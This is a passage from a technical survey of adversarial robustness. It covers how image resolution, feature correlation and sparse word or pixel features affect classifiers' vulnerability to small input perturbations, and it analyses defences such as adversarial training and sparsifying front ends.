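The typical width of the box is then e^(−λ). Estimating λ requires more images than there are values per image, so the images were limited to 32 to 96 pixels per side, and at least 30,000 per class were generated by flipping, rotating, cropping and otherwise altering the originals. As resolution increased, the average λ rose from 0.80 to 2.91 for VegSeed, from 0.82 to 2.27 for Food-30 and from 1.28 to 2.70 for ResynthDB. For VegSeed, the typical width of the box fell from 0.45 to 0.05.

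Part of this rise may come from the method. At 96 pixels per side, an image has 27,648 values, almost as many as the number of images in some classes, and a box fitted to so few images will be too narrow in some directions. But even the lowest averages make the Shafahi bound useless. The box gives a density U of at least e^(λn), so the bound can give a guarantee at high resolution only if the MSE exceeds λ/π. For λ = 0.80, that threshold is 0.25, which is enough to turn any image grey and hundreds of times larger than any MSE in the table.

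The classes thus became more localized while the networks became easier to attack. This does not contradict the theory, since localization is necessary for robustness but not sufficient. The study did not measure how well separated the classes are, a measurement that Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues consider generally intractable for real images.

### Evidence from other resolution experiments

Haldar, Xing and Song (2024), in *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability*, estimated the intrinsic dimension of images, meaning the number of directions in which they vary locally. For photographs of dogs and churches, one estimate rose only from 29 to 31 when the resolution increased from 64 to 320 pixels per side. ResNet18 networks reached about 99% accuracy at every resolution, but ℓ∞ attacks succeeded more often on the larger images. The similar accuracy makes it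 less likely that this happened because larger images were harder to classify.

They also added a plain grey border to MNIST digits. Convolutional networks became more vulnerable as the border grew, even though its pixels never vary and so add no information. The border may also have affected shift invariance, so the experiment does not separate the effect of the number of inputs from the effect of the network's design.

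Higher resolution does not always reduce robustness. *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (2023) tested adversarially trained classifiers on images of different sizes, and all of them were most robust at 256 or 288 pixels per side, above their training resolution. For ℓ2 attacks with a constant budget per pixel, the gain was marginal. These results may differ from those of the 2026 study because the two studies measured different things. The 2023 paper measured the share of all images that a classifier still labels correctly under attack, which rises if the classifier is more accurate to begin with. In the 2026 study, Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues measured distortion only on images the network had labelled correctly. They note that at very small perturbations, their high-resolution networks could also have higher overall accuracy.

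### Separating the images from the networks

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues say they cannot tell whether the trend comes from high-dimensional geometry, the structure of real images or the design of the networks. Their larger images had more detail, but also gave the convolutional networks more inputs and the attacker more values to change.

The CLIP networks resize every image to 224 by 224 pixels, so they always have the same number of inputs. On Food-30, the MSE for the undefended version still fell from 4.0 to 0.6 millionths between 64 and 400 pixels. A growing input layer cannot explain this, but finer detail or the attacker's greater freedom might. *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection* (2022) tested that freedom with a vision transformer that detects images unlike its training data. Attacks on the small image before enlargement were less successful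 than attacks on the enlarged image. This is expected, because the attacker could also apply the enlarged version of any small-image perturbation directly to the large image.

If the small images are block averages of the large ones, geometry alone cannot force the MSE to fall at the higher resolution, because the averaging argument used for the enlarged digits gives a classifier there with the same accuracy and at least the same robustness per pixel. The argument applies only approximately to the study's images, which were resized with bilinear interpolation, a method that does not weight all pixels equally. The argument also does not settle whether the extra accuracy from fine detail has to reduce robustness.

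An experiment to separate these causes could train one network design with 400-by-400 inputs on two versions of the same photographs. One version would keep its full detail. The other would be averaged down to 50 pixels per side, then enlarged by copying each pixel into an 8-by-8 block. The network and the attacker would have the same number of inputs in both cases, so a difference in robustness would have to come from the detail in the images or from how training uses it.

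Researchers could test the effect of size with a matching network for the 50-pixel images, whose filters cover the same part of the picture. If the large network were more vulnerable on the copied pixels than the small network on the originals, the cause would be the network and its training, because copying pixels leaves the best possible robustness per pixel unchanged. To test whether fine detail unavoidably reduces robustness, researchers would also need to compare adversarially trained networks at equal accuracy, with and without block averaging before the first layer.

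## Whether correlation raises or lowers vulnerability in exactly solvable models

The bound by Prescott and colleagues allows classifiers to be more robust when features are strongly correlated, but in the earlier two-feature example, correlation brought the most accurate boundary closer to the data. For normally distributed classes, one can calculate both effects exactly. Which effect is larger depends on the direction of the class difference relative to the principal components.

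### One correlation, different class means

Suppose again that two features each have a variance of 1 within each class, but let the class means be (1, 1) and (−1, −1). The class difference now lies exactly along the first principal component, the sum of the features. If the correlation is ρ, the variance there is 1 + ρ, and the most accurate rule has weights

Σ⁻¹μ = μ/(1 + ρ)

These weights point in the same direction for every ρ, so the distance from each class mean to the boundary stays at √2 ≈ 1.41. The accuracy is Φ(√(μᵀΣ⁻¹μ)), which here equals Φ(√(2/(1 + ρ))). It falls as ρ rises because a higher correlation spreads both classes along the line joining their means. The table compares this case with the earlier means, ±(1, 0.8).

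| Correlation | Accuracy, means ±(1, 1) | Distance | Accuracy, means ±(1, 0.8) | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92.1% | 1.41 | 90.0% | 1.28 |
| 0.5 | 87.6% | 1.41 | 85.5% | 1.25 |
| 0.8 | 85.4% | 1.41 | 84.1% | 1.00 |
| 0.95 | 84.4% | 1.41 | 86.6% | 0.42 |
| 0.99 | 84.2% | 1.41 | 95.3% | 0.20 |

With means ±(1, 0.8), the class difference lies mostly along the sum of the features, where the mean has a length of 1.27, and only slightly along their difference, where it has a length of 0.14. The most accurate rule divides the mean along each direction by the variance in that direction. At a correlation of 0.95, this gives weights of 1.27/1.95 = 0.65 and 0.14/0.05 = 2.83, so the direction with a ninth of the signal gets more than four times the weight. As the correlation increases from zero, accuracy falls until 0.8, where the rule ignores the second feature, then rises because the difference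 between the features becomes almost free of noise. The distance from each class mean to the decision boundary falls over the whole range.

If the means are ±(1, −1), the difference between the classes lies entirely along the low-variance component. The distance is again 1.41 at every correlation, but at a correlation of 0.95 the rule is almost never wrong.

Suppose an attacker has an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. Without correlation, the most accurate rule classifies 82.0% of attacked inputs correctly for both ±(1, 1) and ±(1, −1). A correlation of 0.95 lowers this to 74.4% for ±(1, 1) and raises it to over 99.9% for ±(1, −1). Low variance is therefore harmless when the class difference lies entirely in the low-variance direction. The boundary moves closer when the class difference is split unevenly between components with different variances.

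### The best rule for a given budget

Against an ℓ2 attacker with budget ε, a linear rule with weights w is right with probability

Φ((w·μ − ε‖w‖₂) / √(wᵀΣw))

The numerator is the average score minus the attacker's effect, and the denominator is the spread of the scores within a class. Three steps give the best weights:

1. At the maximum, the gradient of the fraction is zero, which makes μ − εw/‖w‖₂ a multiple of Σw.
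2. Rescaling w does not change any decision, so we can choose its length to make the multiple 1.
3. Writing τ for ε/‖w‖₂ turns the condition into μ − τw = Σw.

Solving for w gives

w = (Σ + τI)⁻¹μ, where τ‖(Σ + τI)⁻¹μ‖₂ = ε

Here I is the identity matrix, so the rule adds τ to the variance along every principal component. The second equation determines τ from the budget. Kumano (2026), in *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures*, states this as a lemma and credits closely related results to Bhagoji and colleagues and to Dan and colleagues.

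No nonlinear classifier has higher worst-case accuracy than the linear classifier with weights w. Suppose the attacker moves every positive input by −τw and every negative one by +τw. These perturbations have length ε and leave two normal classes with means ±(μ − τw) = ±Σw. The most accurate classifier for those classes has weights Σ⁻¹Σw = w. No other classifier is therefore more accurate against this attack, which is also the worst attack for w.

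With no attacker, τ is zero and the rule is the most accurate one. As the budget approaches ‖μ‖₂, τ grows without limit, the differences between the variances stop mattering, and the weights turn towards the centroid direction. With a budget of ‖μ‖₂ or more, an attacker can make the two classes identical. The table shows these changes for means ±(1, 0.8) and a correlation of 0.95.

| Budget | τ | Weights | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Distance |
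|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | (2.46, −1.54) | 86.6% | 86.6% | 0.42 |
| 0.078 | 0.05 | (1.45, −0.55) | 85.8% | 82.7% | 0.65 |
| 0.164 | 0.2 | (0.82, 0.02) | 84.1% | 79.9% | 1.02 |
| 0.452 | 1 | (0.40, 0.21) | 82.7% | 72.7% | 1.26 |
| 1.28 (limit) | ∞ | (1, 0.8), up to scale | 82.2% | 50.0% | 1.28 |

Under an attack of size 0.164, the best rule is right 79.9% of the time, compared with 78.9% for the centroid rule and 75.2% for the rule that is most accurate on clean data. The best rule gives up about 2.5 percentage points of clean accuracy and more than doubles the distance. Most of this gain comes from the low-variance component, where adding τ = 0.2 raises the variance from 0.05 to 0.25, while the variance of the other component rises only from 1.95 to 2.15. The robust training that Ilyas and colleagues analysed had a similar effect, but it followed a different formula because it fitted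 distributions instead of minimising classification errors.

Kumano shows that the most accurate rule is not the most robust one when the principal components along which the class means differ have two or more distinct variances. If there is only one variance, as with means ±(1, 1), adding τ shortens w without changing its direction, so the same rule is both the most accurate and the most robust.

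Kumano applied this to linear transformers, which are simplified transformers that read labelled examples as part of their input and classify a new input without changing their weights. After ordinary training, these networks fall short of the best robust accuracy whenever there are two or more distinct variances, even with unlimited data. After adversarial training on many such tasks, deep enough networks can approach it. In a simulation with 100 features and ten distinct variances, a ten-layer network given adversarial training came very close to the lowest possible error under attack, while one given ordinary training stayed far from it.

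### Attacks that leave the true class unchanged

The calculation so far lets the attacker move an input straight towards the other class, which may change its true class. *Understanding and Quantifying Adversarial Examples Existence in Linear Classification* (Shi and Ding, 2019) therefore sets a separate limit on movement along the line between the class means. In its example, an image has 19 by 19 noisy pixels, and only the centre pixel has a different mean in each class, 4 in one and −4 in the other. The attacker has a total ℓ2 budget of 5.7, equivalent to changing every pixel by 0.3, but can change the centre pixel by at most 1.2.

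Suppose the noise in each pixel has a standard deviation of 1. A classifier that uses only the centre pixel is wrong on 0.3% of images under this restricted attack. Without the restriction, it would be wrong on 95.5%, but many of the attacked images would then look like the other class to a person too. Tilting the weights by 30° towards the uninformative pixels leaves the classifier right on 99.97% of unaltered images, but the restricted attack then makes it wrong on 64%.

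Shi and Ding conclude that a linear classifier can resist restricted attacks even when the classes are just far enough apart to be classified accurately. For it to resist unrestricted attacks with a constant budget per feature, the separation must grow in proportion to √d.

In *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification* (ICML 2026), Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro study a model in which a target classifier with weights w⋆ determines the true class, and a second classifier with weights ŵ is trained to match it. They count a perturbation δ as label-preserving only if it leaves the target's score exactly unchanged (w⋆·δ = 0). This is stricter than necessary, since a score can change without changing sign, so the resulting error rates are lower bounds on the damage that label-preserving attacks can do.

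Such an attack cannot use the part of ŵ that points along w⋆. It can only use the perpendicular part, ŵ⊥. For an ℓ2 budget, a successful attack on an input x exists exactly when

ε‖ŵ⊥‖₂ ≥ |ŵ·x|

This is the boundary-distance formula with ŵ⊥ in place of ŵ. In the earlier four-feature example, with weights (4, 2, −2, 1) and a score of 3, the ℓ2 distance was 0.6. If the true class depends only on the first feature, ŵ⊥ is (0, 2, −2, 1), which has length 3, so the distance for label-preserving attacks is 1. For other norms, the condition uses the smallest dual norm of ŵ − νw⋆ over all numbers ν. In the example, requiring attacks to preserve the label raises the ℓ∞ distance from 0.33 to 0.6. A classifier perfectly aligned with the target has no perpendicular part, so no budget is large enough for a label-preserving attack to succeed.

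When the inputs are normally distributed with mean zero and covariance Σ, the probability that a successful ℓ2 attack exists is

2Φ(ε‖ŵ⊥‖₂ / √(ŵᵀΣŵ)) − 1

The covariance appears only in the denominator, which is the standard deviation of the classifier's scores. When the scores spread more widely, fewer inputs lie near the boundary. Goh's formula for robust usefulness contains a similar ratio of the attacker's effect to natural variation.

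Correlation can either raise or lower vulnerability in the earlier example of two neighbouring pixels, which have a variance of 1.9 along their sum and 0.1 along their difference. The table gives the probability that a label-preserving attack with a budget of 0.2 succeeds.

| True class depends on | Angle between classifier and target | Correlation 0 | Correlation 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 30° | 8.0% | 6.6% |
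| Sum | 60° | 13.8% | 18.5% |
| Difference | 30° | 8.0% | 10.7% |
| Difference | 60° | 13.8% | 11.4% |

Correlation lowers vulnerability when most of the classifier's squared weight lies along the sum, and raises it when most lies along the difference. If the true class depends on the sum, correlation therefore protects a nearly correct classifier but makes one tilted mostly toward the difference more vulnerable.

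### Steeper spectra

Vilucchio and colleagues extend the calculation to many features by letting the variance along component i be proportional to i^(−β). The larger β is, the more steeply the variances fall. They keep the total variance fixed, place the target on the first principal component and set the angle between classifier and target at 60°. The classifier's errors, meaning the weight in ŵ⊥, lie either on the ten components after the first or on the remaining ones, the tail of the spectrum. For 128 features with an average variance of 1 and a budget of 1, their formula gives these attack probabilities:

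| β | Errors on components 2–11 | Errors on components 12–128 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 61.4% | 61.4% |
| 1 | 22.2% | 27.1% |
| 2 | 14.4% | 15.5% |

A steeper spectrum lowers the probability in both columns because it puts more variance on the first component, which carries a quarter of the classifier's squared weight. This spreads out the scores. Errors in the tail raise the probability because they add almost nothing to that spread, but the attacker can exploit them just as much. This effect of tail errors is again boundary tilting, and it matters less here than the overall concentration of variance.

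The first effect depends on which component the target is on. If the target were on component 128 and the errors on components 12 to 127, raising β from 0 to 1 would increase the attack probability from 61.4% to about 82%. Correlation therefore lowers vulnerability in this model because the true class depends on the direction in which the inputs vary most.

When all the variances are equal, adding features makes the classifier more vulnerable. If the inputs keep the same typical length as features are added, and the classifier's errors are random, the probability that an ℓ2 attack with a fixed budget succeeds approaches 1 unless the classifier matches the target exactly. Better training can reduce the mismatch, but some remains whenever the number of examples is only a fixed multiple of the number of features. Vilucchio and colleagues call the resulting attacks "irreducible" under their assumptions.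 If the target weights are known to be sparse or to take only certain values, training may recover them exactly, which would remove the mismatch.

### More features than the class depends on

Vilucchio and colleagues study overparameterized classifiers, which have more parameters than the task requires, in a model where d hidden variables determine the class and the classifier observes p features. If p is greater than d, the first d features are noisy copies of the hidden variables and the rest are pure noise. The attacker changes the hidden variables rather than the features, so weight on a pure-noise feature spreads out the scores but doesn't help the attacker change them.

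They track two error rates. The boundary error is the share of inputs that the classifier gets right until a label-preserving attack changes its answer. The consistent robust error also includes inputs that the classifier gets wrong without an attack, so it equals the ordinary error rate plus the boundary error.

With optimally tuned adversarial training, adding features raised the boundary error slightly but lowered the consistent robust error, so the ordinary error rate must have fallen by more than the boundary error rose. With extremely many features, both trends reversed. The classifier lost alignment with the target and made more ordinary errors, so an attack had fewer correct answers to overturn. Vilucchio and colleagues suggest that this reversal may help explain why experiments on large networks have given conflicting results about whether overparameterization makes the networks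 vulnerable.

A two-layer ReLU network trained on the same artificial data followed the first pattern as the number of features rose from 1,000 to 16,000. On images from MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, the boundary error again rose with the number of features, while the consistent robust error rose or fell depending on the amount of training data. The image labels came from a linear classifier fitted to transformed images, so the task was still close to the one in the theory. The theoretical model may also make extra features look safer than they are, because it assumes the attacker cannot change the observed features directly. An attacker who could do so could exploit the weight on the noise.

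### Features that training can defend at no cost

*A High Dimensional Statistical Model for Adversarial Training* (Tanner, Vilucchio and colleagues, 2024) uses a block-feature model to separate properties that a spectrum alone mixes together. The model divides the features into blocks, each with its own variance, importance for the true class, exposure to attack and protection during training. A target classifier again determines the class, but this time the labels contain some random errors. The trained classifier is linear, and a system of eight equations gives its exact error rates in the limit where the number of examples n and the number of features d grow in proportion.

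The effect of adversarial training depends on whether the attacked directions matter for the class:

- If the attack concentrates on directions perpendicular to the target weights, strong enough adversarial training can neutralise it. The boundary error falls to zero, and the error under attack equals the ordinary error. An accurate classifier does not need weight in these directions, so removing it costs nothing.
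- If the attack concentrates on a direction aligned with the target, protection also removes useful weight. The boundary error falls while the ordinary error rises, and one intermediate training budget is best.

Tanner and colleagues prove that with only one type of feature, the effect of adversarial training on both error rates shrinks at least as fast as d/n, so it makes almost no difference once there is enough data. This resembles Kumano's case with a single distinct variance, where the most accurate rule needs no correction.

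When two blocks of features are equally useful but differ in robustness, adversarial training has a lasting effect. Protecting the less robust block more strongly reduced the boundary error but increased the ordinary error, so the total error could rise or fall. Protecting all features equally worked well, because the same perturbation affects a low-variance feature more than a high-variance one. The best budgeted rule adds the same τ to every variance, which has a similar effect. On CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, equal protection and protection in inverse proportion to the variance were both effective.

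Whether some directions can be defended without losing accuracy depends on how the classes arise. In the block-feature model, the target weights are the most accurate whatever the covariance. When the classes differ in their means, a feature unrelated to the class can still improve accuracy by cancelling noise. For example, if the means are ±(1, 0) and the correlation is 0.95, the second feature alone is useless, but the most accurate rule has weights proportional to (1, −0.95) and is right 99.9% of the time. Removing the second weight increases the distance from the class mean to the boundary from 0.72 to 1 but lowers accuracy to 84.1%.

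Tanner and colleagues also reach a different conclusion about steep spectra than the later paper does. In their model, a larger β leaves a greater share of the features non-robust. Their target gives some importance to every feature, while the later paper's target lies entirely on the first component. Tanner and colleagues also hold the usefulness of the features constant as β changes, while the later paper holds the total variance constant. The two results are compatible because of these differences, and neither gives a general rule for correlated data.

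### Whether the results carry over to deep networks

Hayes (2020), in *Unique properties of adversarially trained linear classifiers on Gaussian data*, warns against drawing conclusions about real images from models like these. The warning rests on a property of linear classifiers that a deep network did not share. Hayes considers two normal classes with independent features of equal variance and means ±μ, where every μⱼ is positive. The training attack has an ℓ∞ budget of ε, and the loss is −y·f(x). Each training step then changes weight j, on average, by

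- η(μⱼ − ε) if the weight is positive
- η(μⱼ + ε) if it is negative

where η is the step size. If ε is larger than μⱼ, a positive weight shrinks in small steps until it falls below zero, and then one large step makes it positive again. With μⱼ = 1, ε = 1.5 and η = 0.5, the weight falls by 0.25 at a time and rises by 1.25, so it is positive about five times as often as it is negative. Training that stops at a random moment will therefore probably end with a positive weight, which is the correct sign.

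With one feature and a budget 20 times the class mean, test accuracy was 84.06%, compared with a maximum of 84.13%. With 100 features, accuracy on unaltered inputs was 100% for budgets up to four times the mean. At ten times the mean, accuracy was between 80% and 90% for two of the loss functions and varied between 0% and 100% for the third. Such large budgets move each class well past the other, so the training data look mislabelled. The accuracy of a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with budgets of 127/255 and 255/255 never rose above 10%, no better than guessing.

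Hayes makes no claim about the robustness of the final linear classifiers, so the objection concerns clean accuracy after extreme training. The proof also treats any positive weights as optimal, which is exactly true only for a single feature. With two features and means ±(1, 1), the weights (1, 0.01) give 84.4% accuracy instead of the optimal 92.1%.

The two classifiers also differ less than they seem to. When ε exceeds μⱼ, the average loss is (ε − μⱼ)|wⱼ| for a positive weight and (ε + μⱼ)|wⱼ| for a negative one, so it is smallest when the weight is zero. The output of a linear classifier that reached this minimum would carry no information about the class, much like the ResNet-18's. Hayes's linear classifiers stayed accurate because their finite training steps kept overshooting the minimum. These training dynamics may therefore not carry over to deep networks, but this doesn't affect the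 formulas for the best rule, which apply only to budgets too small to make the classes identical.

There is also evidence that some linear results hold approximately for deep networks, but it concerns the distance to the boundary, not the role of correlation. If random noise with standard deviation σ makes a linear classifier wrong with probability p, the boundary is at a distance of −σΦ⁻¹(p). For example, noise with σ = 0.1 has a length of about 5.5 in a CIFAR-10 image. If it causes errors 1% of the time, the boundary is only 0.23 away. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) compared this prediction with several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks and found that their adversarial examples were not surprisingly close, given how often the networks failed in noise.

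The linear analysis also suggests that training on random noise is a poor substitute for training on adversarial attacks. *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers* (2023) tested this on CIFAR-10. Training with even large random perturbations did not make the networks significantly less susceptible to attack and greatly reduced their accuracy.

Kumano found the predicted trade-off in six-layer transformers with the usual nonlinear attention. The transformers had to distinguish pairs of image classes they had not seen in training. On Caltech-256 photographs, adversarial training lowered clean accuracy from 78.0% to 74.6% and raised accuracy under attack from 23.8% to 62.4%. On Tiny ImageNet, it lowered clean accuracy from 77.4% to 67.0% and raised accuracy under attack from 27.6% to 52.8%.

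## Whether sparse word features are harder to attack than pixels

In the exactly solvable models, an attacker can change every feature slightly. An attacker cannot slightly change a word feature, because the word is either in the text or not. This might make text classifiers harder to attack than image classifiers, but that depends on how one measures the attack.

### Why the raw comparison misleads

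Adding four words to each spam email got all of them past the linear filter described earlier, which had 10,000 word features. Changing each pixel by 0.25 made the linear classifier of handwritten 3s and 7s, also described earlier, wrong 99% of the time. The table compares the two attacks using the same measures, counting each added word as a change from 0 to 1.

| Measure | Four words added to an email | Every pixel of a digit changed by 0.25 |
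|---|---|---|
| Features changed (ℓ0) | 4 | 784 |
| Sum of all changes (ℓ1) | 4 | 196 |
| Euclidean length (ℓ2) | 2 | 7 |
| Largest single change (ℓ∞) | 1 | 0.25 |

The attack on the email is four times the size of the attack on the digit when measured by the largest change to a single feature. It is smaller by every other measure, and the attack on the digit changes almost 200 times as many features. Whether texts appear harder or easier to attack than images therefore depends on the choice of norm.

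The number of words edited also does not show whether a text's true class has changed. Deleting "not" from "not worth seeing" reverses the meaning of a film review, while adding twenty words below a spam message leaves its offer intact. For images, distance at least roughly tracks what people notice. *Adversarial Examples in Constrained Domains* (Sheatsley, McDaniel and colleagues, 2020) points out that measures based on human perception have no meaning for data such as network traffic, which people do not look at.

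### Matching the weights to the attack

Applying the same methods to both kinds of data is more informative. Demontis and colleagues did this with support vector machines that differ only in the penalty on their weights. The dual norm of the weights depends on how the attacker's budget is measured, so each kind of attack needs its own penalty.

An attacker who prefers to change a few features a lot has an ℓ1 budget, which limits the sum of the absolute changes. The matching penalty is the dual norm, the largest absolute weight, and it tends to give many features the same modest weight. If the attacker has an ℓ∞ budget, which limits the change to each feature, the matching penalty is the ℓ1 norm, which sets many weights to zero.

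For example, suppose b = 0 and a typical input from the positive class has a value of 1 on one strong feature and 0.3 on each of nine weak ones. The table gives the distance from this input to the boundary for three sets of weights.

| Weight on the strong feature | Weight on each weak feature | Score | ℓ1 distance | ℓ2 distance | ℓ∞ distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.3 | 1.81 | 1.81 | 1.35 | 0.49 |
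| 1 | 1 | 3.7 | 3.7 | 1.17 | 0.37 |

Each set of weights gives the largest possible distance for one of the three norms. With equal weights, the weak features add 2.7 to the score, but an ℓ1 attacker still lowers it by only 1 per unit of change. An ℓ∞ attacker can change all ten features at once, so each weak feature helps the attacker as much as the strong one but adds only 0.3 to the score. The classifier is therefore safer against this attacker without the weak features. In the earlier example of ten spam words, spreading the weight made no difference to an ℓ∞ attacker because the words were equally useful.

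Even weights have a practical cost, since a filter with no zero weights needs more memory and computing time. As a compromise, Demontis and colleagues propose an "octagonal" penalty,

(1 − ρ)‖w‖₁ + ρ‖w‖∞

where ρ is between 0 and 1. The first term pushes weights to zero, and the second limits the largest weight. Raising ρ gives up sparsity for security against ℓ1 attacks.

They tested five penalties on three kinds of data. The spam filter used the 200 most informative words from a public email collection. The malware detector counted 114 keywords in PDF files, and the attacker could only add keywords, since removing one might break the file. The digit classifier separated 8s from 9s. Each training set had only 500 examples.

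| Data | Attack | Most secure penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Spam | A few words added or deleted | Largest weight |
| PDF malware | A few keywords added | Largest weight |
| Digits | A few pixels changed a lot (ℓ1) | Largest weight; octagonal |
| Digits | Many pixels changed slightly (ℓ2) | Squared ℓ2; elastic net |

On the spam and malware data, the octagonal penalty gave reasonable security with far more zero weights than the penalty on the largest weight. On the malware data, it was also more secure than the standard ℓ2 penalty, although it produced less even weights. Demontis and colleagues explain that their measure of evenness allows for attackers who can change a feature in any way, while the attacker in the malware test could only increase the counts.

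The results support the claim that even weights protect against attacks on few features. The evidence that sparse weights protect against attacks on many features is weaker. The attack on many pixels had an ℓ2 budget, so the experiments never tested whether sparse weights are best against an ℓ∞ attack. The digit results also come from a single image of a 9, which Demontis and colleagues offer as an illustration.

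### One attack on digits and emails

Li, Vorobeychik and Chen (2016), in *A General Retraining Framework for Scalable Adversarial Classification*, compared the vulnerability of digits and emails more directly. Their attacker starts from a malicious input xᵢ, which has a positive score, and looks for the x that minimises

f(x) + exp(λ√(‖x − xᵢ‖₂² + 1))

The first term favors a low score, and the second penalizes distance. A small λ weakens this penalty. The search picks features at random, one at a time, and changes each one if this improves the total. If the result would still have a positive score, the attacker leaves the input unchanged.

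The digit images had 784 pixels. The emails, from the Enron collection, had 2,000 features, each the relative frequency of a word. Logistic regression, a linear support vector machine and a network with three hidden layers were all considerably more vulnerable on the emails, though the gap was much smaller for the network. Li and colleagues suggest that the two classes are easier to separate in the digit task.

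The units may also contribute. A word that occurs once in a 200-word email has a relative frequency of 0.005, so deleting it moves the email by only 0.005. Turning a pixel from black to white moves an image by 1 if brightness runs from 0 to 1. The same λ therefore penalizes word edits very little, so the experiment does not establish that emails are easier for a spammer to attack in practice.

Li and colleagues also tested the classifiers on emails with 2,000 binary word features. The ranking of the classifiers changed, as it did between two digit tasks.

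| Task | Network compared with linear classifiers |
|---|---|
| Emails, word frequencies | More robust |
| Emails, binary words | Less robust |
| Digits, two classes | More robust |
| Digits, making a 1 or 4 pass as a 2 or 7 | Less robust |

In the last task, the attack had to make a digit look almost like a 2 before the linear support vector machine classified it as a 2, while the network was fooled with much less noise. The type of feature and the attacker's goal can thus reverse the ranking of classifiers by robustness, even on the same underlying data. Comparing one text classifier with one image classifier cannot separate these influences from the effect of sparse features.

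Retraining largely removed the difference between the data sets. Like the game-based training of spam filters described earlier, the method keeps adding the attacker's best responses to the training data until no new ones appear, but it works with any kind of classifier. In practice, this took between 5 and 20 rounds. By the end, the training data contain the best attacks on the final classifier, so its training loss is at least as large as its loss under attack. The retrained classifiers stayed accurate on both digits and emails however lightly the attacker was penalized for changing inputs, and they lost little or no accuracy on unaltered inputs.

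Li and colleagues also used data from an earlier experiment in which people rewrote ten spam and phishing emails to get them past a filter. People were much less successful than the automated attack. The automated attack can set word frequencies to any values, while a person has to write a message that still works. Attacks on features may therefore exaggerate how vulnerable text classifiers are in practice.

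### Sparse inputs and sparse weights

Sparse inputs are easy to confuse with sparse weights, but the two affect an attacker differently.

Suppose a spam filter's dictionary has 20,000 words and an email contains 200 of them. The attacker can delete at most 200 words but can insert any of the other 19,800, so a sparse input limits deletions but hardly limits insertions. If the filter has non-zero weights on only 500 words, the attacker has at most 500 useful edits. But if a few of those weights are large, the filter is still easy to evade.

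Images can also be sparse. A handwritten digit image is mostly black background, but an ℓ∞ attacker can brighten every background pixel slightly. Zeros in the input protect a classifier only if something prevents the attacker from changing them or removes the changes.

### Keeping only the largest coefficients

A defence can remove such changes if its designer knows where an unaltered image has little content. *Sparsity-based Defense against Adversarial Attacks on Linear Classifiers* (Marzi, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues, 2018) uses a sparsifying front end, a processing step before the classifier. This step describes the image as a weighted sum of N fixed patterns, keeps the K largest coefficients, and sets the rest to zero. The patterns are wavelets, small patches of light and dark at various positions and sizes. Because neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated, a few wavelets can reproduce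 most of an image.

To see how this weakens an ℓ∞ attack, let ψₖ be pattern k, with length 1 and perpendicular to the other patterns. Suppose the image consists of exactly K patterns and the attack e is too small to change which patterns the front end keeps. Marzi and colleagues model the weights as independent random numbers that are equally likely to be positive or negative, with average absolute value μ.

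1. Without the front end, the attacker chooses e = ε·sign(w) and moves the score by ε‖w‖₁, which is about εNμ.
2. With the front end, only the parts of e along the kept patterns reach the classifier. The score moves by the sum of (ψₖ·w)(ψₖ·e) over these K patterns.
3. If the attacker does not adapt and still uses e = ε·sign(w), each term averages εμ. Products that involve two different pixels average to zero, and the remaining terms are weighted by the squared entries of ψₖ, which add up to 1.
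4. The total is therefore about εKμ, a fraction K/N of the original effect.

An attacker who knows about the front end can do better by aiming at the part of the weights that lies along the kept patterns. The score then moves by at most

ε Σ |ψₖ·w| ‖ψₖ‖₁

where the sum runs over the kept patterns. The factor ‖ψₖ‖₁ is small if the pattern covers few pixels. For instance, a pattern spread evenly over four pixels has entries of ±½ and an ℓ1 norm of 2, while one spread evenly over all 784 pixels of a digit image has an ℓ1 norm of 28.

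With weights of ±1 and K = 16, about 2% of 784, the attack moves the score by 784ε if there is no front end. An attacker who ignores the front end moves it by about 16ε. An attacker who accounts for the front end moves the score by at most 32ε on average if each pattern covers four pixels, but possibly by as much as 448ε if each covers the whole image. The defence therefore needs a basis in which images are sparse and the patterns are local.

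The front end keeps the same patterns under attack if the smallest kept coefficient is larger than 2εM, where M is the largest ‖ψₖ‖₁. This is because an attack can lower a kept coefficient by at most εM and raise a discarded one from zero to at most εM.

The defence fails for a bag of words because the same condition cannot be met. Each word is its own pattern, so M = 1. Every kept coefficient is 1, and an edit also has size 1, so the condition would require 1 to exceed 2. An inserted word looks exactly like a genuine one, so the front end cannot filter it out. Sparsity therefore protects against many small changes, which cannot easily imitate a large coefficient, but not against a few edits that each change a whole word.

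Marzi and colleagues tested the front end on a linear support vector machine that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s. They retrained the classifier on the processed images and allowed the attack to change each pixel by about an eighth of its range. In *Combating Adversarial Attacks Using Sparse Representations* (2018), Gopalakrishnan, Marzi and colleagues applied the same idea to a four-layer convolutional network that recognised all ten digits, with changes of up to a quarter of the range. They treated the network as linear around each image and computed the attack from the weights of that linear approximation.

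| Attack | Linear, no front end | Linear, front end | Convolutional, no front end | Convolutional, front end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the front end | 0% | 97.3% | 8.9% | 88.8% |
| Takes it into account | 0% | 94.6% | 8.9% | 84.0% |

On unaltered 3s and 7s, the linear classifier's accuracy was 98.2% without the front end and 98.6% with it, so the defence did not reduce accuracy. The theory explains these results only in part, because trained weights are not random and the wavelets in the experiment are not exactly perpendicular. The stronger attack assumes that the kept patterns stay the same. An attacker who tried to change which patterns survive might do more damage, and neither paper tested such an attack. MNIST digits, with their plain backgrounds, are unusually easy to describe with a few patterns, so photographs would be a harder test.

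### Sparse principal components

A related defence uses components that each depend on only a few pixels. Unlike the wavelet front end, it uses the same components for every image. *Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers* (Steunou, Druilhe and Saue, 2025) compares ordinary principal components with sparse ones, which give a non-zero weight to about 5% of the pixels.

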